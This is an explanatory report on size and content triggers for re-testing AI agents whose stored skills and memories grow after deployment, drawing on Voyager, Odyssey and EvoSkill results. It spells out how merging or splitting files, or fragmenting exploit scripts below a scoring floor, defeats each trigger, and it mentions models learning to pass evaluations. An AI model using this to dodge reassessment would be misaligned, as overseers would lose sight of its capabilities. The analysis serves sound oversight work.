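# Size and content triggers for reassessing AI agents that accumulate skills and memories

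## Stored skills, stored memories and the decision to test an agent again

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. The model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, normally stay fixed after release, but many agents still change with use because they write notes, instructions and programs to files and read them back days or months later. Before and around release, developers test their systems for dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could enable severe harm, such as carrying out cyberattacks or helping to make biological weapons. An agent that has since stored new procedures and code may be able to do things it could not do when it was tested, so somebody has to decide when to test it again.

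### How an agent changes while its weights stay fixed

A language model on its own keeps nothing from one session to the next. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent that completes a task gains no lasting advantage when the same task comes back, because the system discards the transcript containing the procedure it worked out. Developers address this by giving the agent storage it can write to. A memory store is the set of records, such as facts, notes and accounts of past episodes, that an agent keeps outside the model's weights and can read in later sessions. A skill is a saved, reusable procedure written as instructions, code or both, and a skill library is the set of skills that an agent can search and load.

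Suppose an agent spends an hour working out how to publish a company's website, then saves the commands that worked. A week later, a user asks for the same thing. Retrieval, the step that picks which stored items the model sees for a given task, puts the saved file in front of the model. The agent follows it and finishes in minutes, although the model's weights haven't changed. Li (2026), in *Dynamic Agent Skills*, treats the library of saved skills at time $t$, written $\mathcal{L}_t$, as part of the agent's state, and the step from $\mathcal{L}_t$ to $\mathcal{L}_{t+1}$ as a learning rule. The idea goes back at least to Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays Minecraft and saves the programs that work, but most of the research is new. Of the 124 papers in Li's survey, which stops at the end of May 2026, 103 date from 2026.

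New skills can make an agent more accurate even when its model stays the same. Alzubi, Provenzano and colleagues (2026) tested this in *EvoSkill* by changing only the skills used with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. One agent attempted a small set of training questions. Another compared the failures with the correct answers and proposed a new skill or an edit to an old one, and a third wrote the files. The system kept a new version only if it scored among the best so far on separate validation questions. On OfficeQA, 246 questions about text and tables in US Treasury bulletins, exact-match accuracy rose from 60.6% to about 68%. On SealQA, where web searches return conflicting or unhelpful results, it rose from 26.6% to 38.7%. Alzubi and colleagues ran each OfficeQA configuration only once, so the smaller differences between configurations may be chance.

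One of the SealQA skills made the agent keep searching and check several sources before it committed to an answer. When that skill was moved unedited to BrowseComp, a different test of web browsing, the score went from 43.5% to 48.8%. The gain is only about seven questions in a sample of 128, so the evidence is thin, but it suggests that what an agent stores during one kind of work can raise its score on a test of another kind.

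Adding or rewriting skills can also make an agent worse. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (Chen, 2026), models repeatedly rewrote expert-written skills without any task, trial run or judgment to guide them. Every model did worse with the rewritten skills on every benchmark. After thirty rounds, scores on SkillsBench, a test of how much skills help agents, had fallen by 15 points on average. The rewriting moved each skill toward what the model would have written unaided, and expert knowledge that the model would not have included was lost first. Similarly, in an earlier SkillsBench result cited in the survey *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), skills curated by people raised pass rates by 16.2 percentage points on average, while skills the models generated themselves lowered them by 1.3. EvoSkill probably avoided this problem because it used correct answers and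 a validation score to remove bad skills.

### Procedures, code and facts

Agents store three kinds of content: written procedures, executable code and facts. A written procedure might tell the agent to check that it has not copied a figure from the neighbouring cell of a table, and EvoSkill produced a skill close to this one. Code might be a short program that fills in a form, and a fact might be the layout of a database or a user's time zone. A written procedure helps only as far as the model can follow it. A program does the same thing whichever model starts it, so an agent can run code that its model could not have written. A fact can supply the one detail that an otherwise competent agent lacked.

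Jiang and colleagues draw the line between skills and memories where psychologists draw it between knowing how and knowing that. Skills encode how to act, and memories record what happened or what is the case. They define a skill formally as a tuple

$$S = (C, \pi, T, R).$$

Here the condition $C$ takes the current observation and goal and returns 1 if the skill applies and 0 otherwise. The policy $\pi$ maps observations and the history so far to the next action or to a call to another skill, so skills can nest. $T$ tests whether the skill has finished, and $R$ is the interface through which the agent calls the skill, which consists of a name, parameters and return values.

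In practice most skills are much less formal than that. Anthropic published a common file format for skills as an open standard in December 2025. Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026), dated 22 October, reports more than 70 agent platforms that use the format, 1 million published skills and nearly 280 million installations. Agent Skills' *Specification* defines a skill as a folder with at least one text file, named SKILL.md. The file begins with a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024, which should cover what the skill does and when to use it. The description serves as $C$. The body follows in free text and contains whatever instructions the writer thinks useful. The format has no field for $T$, so a skill that needs a stopping rule has to state it in the body. The folder may also hold scripts, reference documents, and assets such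 as templates or data tables.

The agent loads skills in stages. At startup it loads the name and description of every installed skill, at about 100 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one). When it activates a skill, it loads the body, which the specification recommends keeping under 5,000 tokens, and it opens the other files only as the task requires. Anthropic's *Agent Skills* uses a skill for handling PDF files as its running example. When a user asks Claude to extract and summarise a document's text, Claude matches the request to the skill's description, reads SKILL.md and follows the instructions. It doesn't open the form-filling guide in the same folder because the task doesn't involve a form. If it did, Claude could run the script that fills forms, and only the script's output, not its code, would enter the model's context.

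Files that the agent never opens take up none of its context, so Anthropic sees no practical limit on how much a skill can contain. Only the name and description are always visible, and they may be a tiny fraction of the skill, which makes them an incomplete record for anyone keeping track of a store.

### Products that keep stores in late 2026

Hermes Agent, from Nous Research, goes furthest in writing its own skills. It runs on the user's computer or on a rented server. Nous Research claims in *Hermes Agent* that it "gets more capable the longer it runs", but Chen's results are a reason for caution about that claim. According to Nous Research's *Skills System*, the system prompt instructs the agent to record a workflow when it has worked out several steps worth repeating, when it has found a way past errors and dead ends, or when the user has corrected its approach. By default, the agent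 can create, edit and delete skills without anyone's approval, including in a background review that runs after it has finished a turn. Owners can switch on an approval gate to check each change first.

In the same software, the number of skills only loosely reflects how much a library holds. A command called "/learn" turns a whole book or a stack of papers into one skill, with a short main file and a distilled file for each chapter or topic. Nous Research's maintenance process, the curator, marks skills as stale after 30 days without use, archives them after 90, and merges ones that overlap, so an agent's skill count can fall in a month when it learned a lot.

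Owners can also install skills written by others. The sources that Hermes lists by default include two collections that together hold about 480 scientific skills, in subjects such as chemistry and bioinformatics. Hermes scans the skills it installs, but the threats that Nous Research names are mostly threats to the owner, such as stolen data, hidden instructions and destructive commands, so a skill that gave the agent new knowledge of chemistry could pass the scan.

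Other products keep mainly memories. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an auto memory feature that is on by default in sessions on the user's own machine. Claude saves notes on the user's role and preferences, corrections, approaches the user has confirmed, ongoing projects, and where to find outside information. Each new conversation starts with the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index file, whichever comes first, and Claude opens the detailed files when it needs them. The notes stay on that one machine until the user or Claude deletes them, so two people who install the same version on the same day will have different agents a month later, and the company that tested the model may have seen neither person's notes.

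OpenAI's coding agent Codex can turn past sessions into local memory files in the background, though as of May 2026 OpenAI's *Memories* described the feature as off by default. ChatGPT has had a memory since 2024. At first, users asked it to remember particular things. A year later it also began to draw on past chats, a process OpenAI named "dreaming". The technology site Thurrott reported when the 2026 version began rolling out that it writes a summary about each user and updates it in the background.

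Agent makers tend to separate skills from memories by how the agent uses them. Nous Research's *Working with Skills* offers the rule of thumb that what belongs in a reference document is a skill and what belongs on a sticky note is a memory. The two categories overlap, however. Codex's memories may include recurring workflows and known pitfalls, which are effectively procedures, and a skill folder may contain only facts to look up. Someone who examined only the skill library would therefore miss part of what an agent has learned to do.

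### What a capability test covers

In a dangerous-capability assessment, evaluators give a system tasks that stand in for harmful work, such as breaking into a practice network, finding the fault in a laboratory protocol, or running a machine-learning research project without help. They use good prompts, suitable tools and repeated attempts to get the system's best performance, because a low score is reassuring only if the system cannot do the task, and a poor prompt can make a capable system fail. The developer then compares the results with thresholds above which it would add safeguards or hold back a release.

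An evaluation result applies to the system as tested, including its weights, surrounding software, tools, time limit and stored skills and memories. A test of a fresh installation with an empty library therefore may not show what the agent can do once it has accumulated skills. For example, an agent that failed only one step of a simulated break-in might complete it with a script for that step, which it could write after a lucky success or install from a public collection. Evaluators can anticipate some of this by loading relevant skills before the test, but they cannot load skills the agent has yet to write. Similarly, Li observes that benchmarks for skill-using agents often report a final score without showing how performance changed as the library changed.

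All of this concerns capability, which is what a system is able to do, rather than propensity, which is what it tends to do. An agent may be able to delete a company's records but never do it unless told to. A stored item can change an agent's capability without changing its propensity, or the reverse. A working attack script gives an agent an ability, even if the agent isn't inclined to use it. A note that the user dislikes being asked for confirmation adds no ability, but it makes the agent more likely to act without asking. The note doesn't guarantee this behavior because Claude, for example, treats its memory files as context and not as enforced settings, according to Anthropic. Evaluators measure capability separately because a user may ask even an agent with mild habits to do something terrible.

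Reassessment means repeating dangerous-capability tests on a system that is already in use. The tests take skilled people, computing time and often specially built environments, and an agent such as Hermes may write to its store after any session, so nobody could rerun them after every change. Operators need an easier way to decide when to test again. Under a size trigger, the operator reassesses an agent once the number or volume of its stored items passes a limit. This is appealing because a program can count files without anyone judging their contents. Under a content trigger, the operator reassesses once enough additions, meaning items written or edited since the last assessment, look relevant to a hazard domain (cyber offence, biology and chemistry, or automated AI research). This directs testing to agents whose stores have changed in ways that could matter.

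## How a size trigger and a content trigger work

Both triggers compare an agent's current store with a record of the store at the last assessment. Neither has a standard form yet. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), an essay about models whose weights keep changing after release, proposes limits on how far a system may drift from the state that evaluators tested, with an automatic retest if it exceeds them. It adds that no mature version of such a trigger exists. The formulas below are therefore illustrations, and their limits and scores are invented.

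### From a snapshot to a limit

When evaluators test an agent, the operator saves a snapshot of its store. A full copy works, and so does a list of fingerprints, which are short codes computed from each file that change whenever the file does. Call the set of items in the snapshot $S_0$ and the set in the store today $S_t$. The additions are

$$\Delta_t = S_t \setminus S_0,$$

meaning every item in the store today whose exact contents were absent from the snapshot. An edited file has new contents, so it lands in $\Delta_t$ along with the new files. If evaluators tested a fresh installation, $S_0$ is empty and everything the agent has stored since then counts as an addition.

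Under a size trigger, the operator calls for reassessment when

$$|\Delta_t| \ge k,$$

where $|\Delta_t|$ is the number of additions and $k$ is the limit. Some files are hundreds of times longer than others, so an operator might prefer to add up tokens. If $\tau(i)$ is the length of item $i$ and $K$ is a limit on total length, the rule becomes

$$\sum_{i \in \Delta_t} \tau(i) \ge K.$$

A content trigger needs one more step. A person or a program reads each addition and gives it a relevance score $r_d(i)$, between 0 and 1, for each hazard domain $d$. The score reflects how plausibly the item could raise the agent's dangerous capability in that domain. The operator then calls for reassessment in domain $d$ when

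$$\sum_{i \in \Delta_t} r_d(i) \ge L_d \quad \text{or} \quad \max_{i \in \Delta_t} r_d(i) \ge M_d.$$

The left-hand condition catches several moderately relevant items that arrive one at a time, and the right-hand condition catches a single item that is worrying by itself, such as a complete working attack tool. The right-hand condition only has an effect if $M_d$ is smaller than $L_d$, because an item that scored $L_d$ would by itself bring the sum to its limit. For example, if the limit on the sum is 1.5, the limit on any one item could reasonably be 0.9.

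The scorer also needs a description of the ability to look for. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) could supply one, since the three areas it tracks are almost the same as the hazard domains here. Its "High" threshold in cybersecurity covers a model that can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. The scorer could judge whether an item would help with each step of such an operation. In biology and chemistry, the High threshold covers a model that could meaningfully help people with basic technical training make known threats. By that standard, a skill that formats a chemistry bibliography would score close to zero, and one that diagnoses failures in a difficult laboratory step would score higher.

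The limits should probably differ between domains. If an agent scored far below the cyber threshold at its last assessment, a few relevant notes are unlikely to push it over, so $L_d$ can be high. If it only just fell short, $L_d$ should be low. A retest matters less for an agent already above the highest threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra meets the framework's highest cybersecurity threshold, "Critical", so an agent built on Astra cannot move up a category by storing attack scripts. It could still become better at attacks, but the framework would already require OpenAI to apply the strictest safeguards.

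### Running the new test

When a trigger fires, evaluators run the dangerous-capability tests on the agent with its real store loaded. They also run them on an empty-store control, which is the same agent with its stored items removed. Write $p_d(S_t)$ for the share of tasks in domain $d$ that the agent solves with its store and $p_d(\varnothing)$ for the share it solves without. The score with the store tells the operator whether the agent has crossed a threshold. The difference,

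$$u_d = p_d(S_t) - p_d(\varnothing),$$

estimates how much the store contributed. Sometimes the control itself does better than the agent did at the last assessment. In that case something besides the store has changed: the developer may have updated the model, or evaluators may have become better at getting good work out of it. OpenAI's framework treats any single attempt to draw out a model's full ability as a lower bound for this second reason.

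The difference is easy to misread when the test is small. Suppose an agent solves 14 of 40 practice break-ins with its store and 8 of 40 without, so that $u_d$ is 15 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is about 10 points, so chance alone could plausibly produce the gap. If evaluators ran each task ten times in each condition and found the same rates, the standard error would drop to about 3 points and chance would be an unlikely explanation. The operator therefore has to do a good deal of testing each time a trigger fires.

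Evaluators should test a copy of the store and reset it before every task. Otherwise, an agent that saves what it learns will carry notes from the first practice network into the second. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative raises a similar problem for models that learn continuously. These models also learn from frequent evaluations, and may learn to pass tests without becoming safer. The problem is easy to fix with a store because the operator can discard the copy.

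OpenAI's framework calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, even if that means building a separate one. Otherwise, a stored note saying that the user is an authorised security tester could raise the score just by making the model more willing to help, and evaluators would mistake this for a gain in capability. If evaluators leave the retrieval of stored items to the agent, a poor search might miss the one file that matters. A determined user could name that file in the request, so a test of the agent's best performance should include runs in which the evaluators name it too.

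An operator could respond to a trigger with automated tests and bring in experts only if the scores come near a warning level. OpenAI similarly separates automated tests, with warning scores set in advance, from what it calls deep dives, such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies. Once the retest is complete, $S_t$ becomes the new $S_0$ and the tally restarts from zero. If evaluators tested only one domain, only that domain's tally should go back to zero.

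### Two agents and two different alarms

Two hypothetical agents are built on the same model and have the same invented limits: $k$ = 100 items, $K$ = 50,000 tokens and, for cyber offence, $L_d$ = 1.5 and $M_d$ = 0.9.

Agent A works in an accounts department. Since its last assessment it has saved 120 spreadsheet skills of about 600 tokens each, totalling 72,000 tokens. Agent B works for a team that attacks its own company's network to find weak points. It has added 12 items, totalling about 9,000 tokens. Nine are report templates and notes on colleagues' preferences, which score zero. The other three concern exploiting software: a checklist for working out which programs a server runs (0.5), an account of an attempt that set off an alarm and how a later one avoided it (0.6), and a script that exploits a common kind of programming error (0.7).

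The size trigger fires for A, whether the operator counts items or tokens, but not for B. The content trigger fires for B because the three scores add up to 1.8, although none of them reaches 0.9 alone. It should not fire for A, but that depends on how small scores are handled. If the program that reads the files gives each of A's 120 spreadsheet skills a cyber score of 0.02 where a careful reader would give zero, the scores add up to 2.4, well over the limit, and the content trigger acts as a slow size trigger. The operator can prevent this by setting a floor that treats any score under 0.1 as zero, which brings A's total to zero.

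The example makes the content trigger look better, partly because of how it is set up. B's three items may add nothing, in which case the retest would show no gap between B and its control. The script might not work on real targets, for example, or the model might already know everything in the checklist. Some of A's skills may write spreadsheet macros, which are small programs that attackers also use. Each rule selects agents to test, and only the retest can show whether the selection was good.

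### Merging, splitting and editing

Li lists ten operations that researchers' systems perform on skill libraries, including adding, merging and splitting skills. The table applies merging and splitting to agents A and B.

| Store | Items added | Tokens added | Cyber score | Fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A as written | 120 | 72,000 | 0 | Both size rules |
| A merges its skills into 4 | 4 | 72,000 | 0 | Token rule only |
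| B as written | 12 | 9,000 | 1.8 | Content rule |
| B merges its 3 exploit items into 1, which scores 0.8 | 10 | 9,000 | 0.8 | None |
| B splits each exploit item into 10 fragments, each under the floor | 39 | 9,000 | 0 | None |

Merging takes A from well over the limit of 100 to far below it, although the agent has lost nothing. The curator in Hermes Agent, which merges overlapping skills, could do this routinely even if nobody intends to avoid a test. Counting tokens mostly solves the problem for A and also detects a whole textbook saved as one skill.

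As the last two rows show, the content trigger's sum also depends on how the content is divided into files. Merging replaces three scores with one, and a fragment of an attack script may look harmless when read alone. If the fragments instead kept the scores of their parent files, B's total would jump to 18 without any gain in ability. An operator could reduce the problem by having the scorer read related files together and score passages of roughly equal length. Keeping the alarm on until the next assessment would also help, because a merge after B's sum had reached 1.5 couldn't cancel the retest. The scorer could still miss items that are harmless separately but dangerous together, and the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of items.

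Counting the files in the folder misses edits, since a rewritten file is still one file. Comparing fingerprints with the snapshot finds every edit, but a corrected typo then counts as much as a new program. For a content trigger, the scorer can read either the changed lines or the whole file. Reading the whole file is safer, because a one-line repair can look trivial by itself but make a broken attack script work. With this method, however, fixing a typo in an exploit script that evaluators have already tested adds the script's full score to the tally again. Further fixes to the same file add nothing more, because the comparison uses only the latest version.

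Both rules miss some changes. Reranking, another of Li's operations, changes which skills the agent is likely to retrieve but not the files, so $\Delta_t$ is empty even if the agent now finds a useful skill it used to overlook. Distilling can move a procedure out of the library and into the model's weights or an add-on to them. The store then shrinks, but the agent keeps the ability.

### The case for counting

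Comparing fingerprints takes a fraction of a second. Counting needs no judgement, so the operator, a regulator and the company that made the model would all get the same number. A company under pressure to ship cannot lower the count by reinterpreting a file. It could raise the limit $k$, but outsiders would notice if $k$ were public.

Privacy may be the better argument for a size trigger. Memory stores hold details of people's work, health and families, and some products, such as Claude Code, keep them on the user's own machine. A size trigger only needs to send one number from that machine, while a content trigger needs something to read the notes. The reading could happen locally, with only the scores sent to the operator, but a high score in biology or cyber offence is itself sensitive information about a person, and for many users it would reflect an ordinary job.

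The size trigger also covers hazards that nobody thought to list. The content trigger covers only three subjects, so an agent could become much better at manipulating people, for example, and add hundreds of items without setting it off.

Size triggers have a precedent in training. From October 2024, an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) called for a comprehensive assessment each time "effective compute" grew fourfold, or once six months of improvements made after the main training run had accumulated. Effective compute is roughly the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. Neither measure required anyone to say which dangerous ability might have grown. The analogy to agents is imperfect because more computing power tends to make a model better at nearly everything, while a larger pile of files has no such general effect. A size trigger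 based on the number of edits would have counted the harmful rewriting in Chen's experiment as growth.

The limit $k$ is also hard to choose. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative observes that a continuously learning model has no natural point, whether after one million interactions or ten million, at which it becomes a new version. The same is true of a store of skills and memories. A high limit lets an agent change a great deal before anyone reassesses it, and a low one uses up the evaluators' time. Anthropic had the second problem when it scheduled an assessment every three months. It lengthened the interval because teams were prioritizing frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods.

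Widely used agents would need far more tests. Suppose 10,000 people each run an agent that saves five items a day. With a limit of 100 items, each agent would need a retest every 20 days, which comes to 500 retests a day. Evaluators can't run that many, so the operator would have to test a sample, and a random sample would consist mostly of agents like A. If one agent in 200 had collected enough hazard-domain material to reach the content limit, a content trigger would require 50 retests over the same 20 days.

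### The case for reading

The content trigger is tied to the reason stored items are a concern, and it also shows evaluators which tests to run. When it fires for agent B, they need to run only the cyber tests. A size trigger gives no reason to prefer one domain over another, so a careful operator would have to test all three.

Stored items also have an advantage over weights because people can read and delete them. An essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative makes this point briefly, then sets memory and retrieval aside to discuss weight updates. If an assistant retrieves a harmful document, its operator can delete the document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove the same material once the assistant has absorbed it into its weights. The essay gives the hypothetical example of a coding assistant whose weights update as people use it. Security researchers discuss vulnerabilities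 with it for legitimate reasons, and after six months its weights contain more knowledge about exploiting software than they did when evaluators tested it, although nobody intended this.

If the same assistant had fixed weights and kept what it learned in files, its operator could list the new files and find the ones about exploits. The essay's other proposals would also be easier to carry out. One is to keep detailed logs of what a model learned from deployment, which a store can provide with little extra work. Another is to separate the parts of a system that stay fixed from the parts that learn, and an agent with fixed weights and a writable store already has that separation.

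Evaluators can also delete items to find out which ones mattered. If agent B's score rises with its store loaded, they can remove the three exploit items and repeat the tests. If the score then falls back to the control's level, the operator has found the cause and can remove or restrict those files while leaving the user's report templates alone. An operator who knew only that agent A had 120 new items would not know which ones to test first.

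Deleting a skill isn't a complete remedy, however. The agent may have copied parts of it into other skills or summarised it in a memory. An agent that wrote an exploit script once can also probably write it again, though perhaps only after many failed attempts. The empty-store control helps estimate what deletion would achieve. If the control succeeds on one attempt in twenty and the agent with its store succeeds every time, deleting the script will make success rare again but not impossible.

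Most of what researchers call skills is text or code, which Li's survey describes as open to inspection and revision without retraining. The exception is skills that take the form of adapters, small sets of extra weights trained for a task and added to a model. Nobody can read an adapter's contents, so a content trigger has nothing to score, and Li lists a test of behaviour as the only available check. The sensible rule is probably to retest whenever the agent gains an adapter, regardless of its description.

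### What developers' published rules count

Developers already publish rules for when they will reassess a model, based on time and judged gains in ability. Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026. It commits the company to reporting on the risks of its models every three to six months, and to a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. The policy no longer includes a rule based on effective compute, and it doesn't mention stored memory or skills.

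OpenAI's framework covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold that existing safeguards don't address. Its examples include agentic systems that substantially extend what AI can do, significant new features on an existing model, and small updates that bring unexpectedly large gains. Switching on memory could count as a significant new feature. Memories that accumulate over the following year are less clearly covered, because OpenAI has deployed nothing new in that time. OpenAI's list of what it tests also doesn't include stored memory or skills.

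That list may not last. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework, although the company was still applying it to Astra in September.

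## What Voyager's experiments show about a growing skill library

A size trigger makes sense only if agents tend to become more capable as their stores grow. Some of the earliest evidence comes from *VOYAGER* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), which describes a Minecraft agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4, a model that newer ones have since replaced. The researchers ran the agent with and without its skill library, which is an early version of the empty-store control.

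Minecraft has no fixed goal. Players gather materials, make tools and explore, and the tools come in a strict order. A wooden pickaxe can mine stone, a stone one can mine iron, and only an iron one or better can mine diamond.

### How Voyager writes, checks and stores a skill

Voyager begins each cycle by prompting GPT-4 to choose a task. The prompt lists the agent's inventory, surroundings, health, and completed and failed tasks, and includes an instruction to discover as many different things as possible. GPT-4 then proposes a task just within the agent's ability, such as crafting a stone pickaxe.

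Next, GPT-4 writes a short JavaScript program to do the task. The program can call functions that the researchers wrote, including ones that mine a block, smelt an ore or attack a creature. The game runs the program and returns messages, for example that the agent is seven iron ingots short of a chestplate. A second copy of GPT-4, the critic, judges from the agent's state whether the task is done. If the task was to kill a zombie, rotten flesh in the inventory counts as proof. When the critic finds a failure, GPT-4 rewrites the program. After four unsuccessful rounds, Voyager moves on to another task.

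Voyager saves a program only if the critic accepts it. GPT-3.5 writes a description of the program, and another model converts the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. When a new task arrives, Voyager embeds a rough plan for it and retrieves the five programs whose descriptions have the most similar embeddings. In a check on 309 samples, the right program was among those five 96.5% of the time.

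GPT-4 receives the five programs when it writes the next one, and the new program can call them. For example, if the agent has no wood, the stored program craftWoodenPlanks calls another that mines a log. Later programs can therefore be short even for long tasks.

### Playing with and without the library

Wang and colleagues ran Voyager three times, with 160 rounds of prompting per run. It collected 63, 58 and 67 different items, an average of 63. AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent that splits a goal into subgoals, found 11, 22 and 25. The 2023 paper reports a 3.3-fold advantage for Voyager, while the journal version, *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), reports a 3.1-fold advantage.

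AutoGPT also lacks Voyager's critic and its way of choosing tasks, so that comparison doesn't isolate the library's effect. A better test compares Voyager with a version that lacks only the library. The table shows the average number of rounds each version took to make its first tool of each material, and how many of its three runs succeeded.

| Tool | With library | Without library |
|---|---|---|
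| Wooden | 6 (3 of 3) | 7 (3 of 3) |
| Stone | 11 (3 of 3) | 9 (3 of 3) |
| Iron | 21 (3 of 3) | 29 (3 of 3) |
| Diamond | 102 (1 of 3) | none (0 of 3) |

The library made almost no difference to the first two tools, and the difference for the iron tool was within the variation between runs. Only the full system made a diamond tool, and only in one run. If the library had no effect and one of the six runs was going to succeed anyway, there would be a 50% chance that the successful run was one with the library.

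The paper's chart of items discovered over time offers slightly more support. Without the library, Voyager tended to stop finding new items in the later stages, while the full version kept finding them. Wang and colleagues give no percentage for this loss, but they do report that choosing tasks at random cut the number of items by 93% and removing the critic cut it by 73%. The critic also decides what enters the library, so the 73% drop may partly reflect the quality of what Voyager stored.

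A late benefit roughly fits the case for a size trigger, since a library with few programs can't help much. However, the tasks became harder as the library grew, and a run that stores more programs has also had more practice in the same world. The experiment compares having a library with having none, so it can't show whether the fiftieth program added as much as the fifth. Later experiments on library size address that question directly.

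### The library in a new world and in another agent

The transfer test is more informative. Wang and colleagues put the agent in a newly generated world with an empty inventory and gave it four new tasks: make a diamond pickaxe, a golden sword and a compass, and fill a bucket with lava. Each agent had three attempts at each task, with a limit of 50 rounds. The researchers also gave Voyager's library to another agent, AutoGPT.

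| Agent | Diamond pickaxe | Golden sword | Lava bucket | Compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| AutoGPT with Voyager's library | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Voyager without its library | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Voyager with its library | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

AutoGPT succeeded in none of 12 attempts without the skill library and in four of 12 with it, and those four successes covered three of the four tasks. If the library had made no difference, there would be about a 1 in 20 chance that all four successes came in the attempts with the library, so chance is a possible explanation but not the most likely one.

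Voyager solved 11 of 12 without the library and all 12 with it. The gain from the store, $u$, was 8 percentage points for Voyager and 33 for AutoGPT with the same files. Voyager had almost no room to improve on this test, so 8 points may understate how much the library could help it on harder tasks.

The library did make Voyager faster. Its averages on the four tasks ranged from 18 to 21 rounds with the library and from 26 to 36 without it. With a limit of 25 rounds instead of 50, Voyager would probably have failed most of the time without the library, and the library would have looked essential. Dangerous-capability tests also limit time and attempts, so an agent that has only become faster may cross a threshold.

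The AutoGPT result means that a weak agent may pass tests it used to fail once its owner copies in a stronger agent's skill library. The size and content triggers would detect the copied library if the operator compares the agent's files with the last snapshot, but not if the operator logs only what the agent writes itself.

Some newer systems share libraries on purpose. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey that traces the skill library in robotics back to Voyager, describes ASPIRE, in which many coding agents draw on a single library. A repair enters the library only after a fresh agent has reproduced its success. Every agent can then use what one agent discovered, so an operator would have to decide which agents to retest.

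### Odyssey and the ready-made library

A strong model wrote Voyager's skill library. In *ODYSSEY*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) studied what a library could do for a weak model. They wrote the library themselves, with 40 basic skills and 183 larger ones built from them, and gave it to versions of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, which can run on a single good graphics card.

Liu and colleagues report performance comparable to Voyager with GPT-4, but their evidence for that comparison is thin. They cite one round in which their agent found 37 different items in 80 calls to the model, against Voyager's published average of 63 in 160 rounds. They didn't run Voyager on GPT-4 themselves because they estimated that each experiment would cost thousands of dollars. Their measured comparisons used weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5.

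The library doesn't fully explain the small model's results, because the model also had extra training on more than 390,000 questions and answers about Minecraft. Across 11 kinds of fight, the trained model won 67 of 88 attempts, while the ordinary Llama model won 40 of 88 with the same library. Voyager on GPT-4o-mini won 23 of 33.

The library accounts for much of the agent's success. When Liu and colleagues removed it and asked the 8-billion-parameter model to write its own programs, as Voyager does, the model could rarely produce code that ran. The library's program for finding a diamond, by contrast, succeeded within ten minutes in 92.5% of 120 trials and within 15 minutes in all of them. That program works out the order of the steps, so the model only has to choose it. These results clearly show that an agent can use code its own model could not have written.

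Odyssey also gives one reason to doubt a trigger based on library size. People who knew the game chose its 223 skills, and the agent received them all at once. An agent that saved 223 programs of its own could gain far less from them, even though the two libraries would have the same count.

### Scoring Voyager's skills by what they make reachable

Minecraft is useful for thinking about a content trigger because its prerequisites are known. Suppose, as an exercise, that making a diamond tool is the dangerous capability. A classifier then has to decide which stored programs bring the agent closer to it. For one of their other tests, Wang and colleagues wrote out a path to a diamond in ten steps:

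1. Mine three logs.
2. Craft a crafting table.
3. Craft a wooden pickaxe.
4. Mine 11 blocks of cobblestone.
5. Craft a stone pickaxe.
6. Craft a furnace.
7. Mine three pieces of iron ore.
8. Smelt the ore.
9. Craft an iron pickaxe.
10. Mine a diamond.

None of the steps involves a fight. The table applies this path to five programs that Wang and colleagues name or print.

| Stored program | Impression from the name | Use in reaching a diamond tool |
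|---|---|---|
| combatZombieWithSword | Violent, involves a weapon | Not on the path |
| smeltFiveRawIron | Routine | Step 8, which the iron pickaxe requires |
| mineTenCobbledDeepslateBelowY0 | Routine | Takes the agent down to the depths where diamonds are common |
| craftWoodenPlanks | Routine | Needed early on, but easy to write again |
| catchFiveFishSafely | Harmless | Not on the path |

Any classifier that looks for alarming words would score the zombie program highest. But the program adds little to the agent's ability to fight, because the researchers had already supplied a function that attacks a chosen creature. Voyager also doesn't need it much for survival, because the agent comes back to life with its inventory intact. Only one of the three exploration runs lists rotten flesh, which zombies drop, among its items, and in that run the agent never found a diamond. In the run that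 produced a diamond sword, the agent collected bones and arrows, so it may have fought skeletons, but it could have made the sword without fighting.

An agent that cannot smelt iron cannot make the pickaxe that mines diamond. Odyssey's program for mining a diamond checks for an iron pickaxe and, if there isn't one, calls the program that makes it, which has prerequisites of its own. Thirteen skills are nested this way. Odyssey's fights also depend on crafting. The planner prepares for a monster by listing equipment to make, and its instructions forbid any other kind of step.

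Being a prerequisite is not enough, though. Almost everything in Minecraft requires wood, so a classifier that flagged every prerequisite would flag nearly the whole library and turn into a size trigger. It also has to ask whether the agent could already manage the step. If a task needs $n$ steps, all of them necessary, and the agent completes step $i$ with probability $p_i$ independently of the others, its chance of finishing is

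$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n.$$

Suppose a task has ten steps, and an agent has a 95% chance of completing each of nine steps but only a 10% chance of completing the tenth. Its chance of finishing the task is about 6.3%. A stored program that raises the weak step to 95% increases that chance to about 60%. A program that makes one of the strong steps certain increases it only to 6.6%, and a program that wins every zombie fight doesn't change it because the task involves no fighting.

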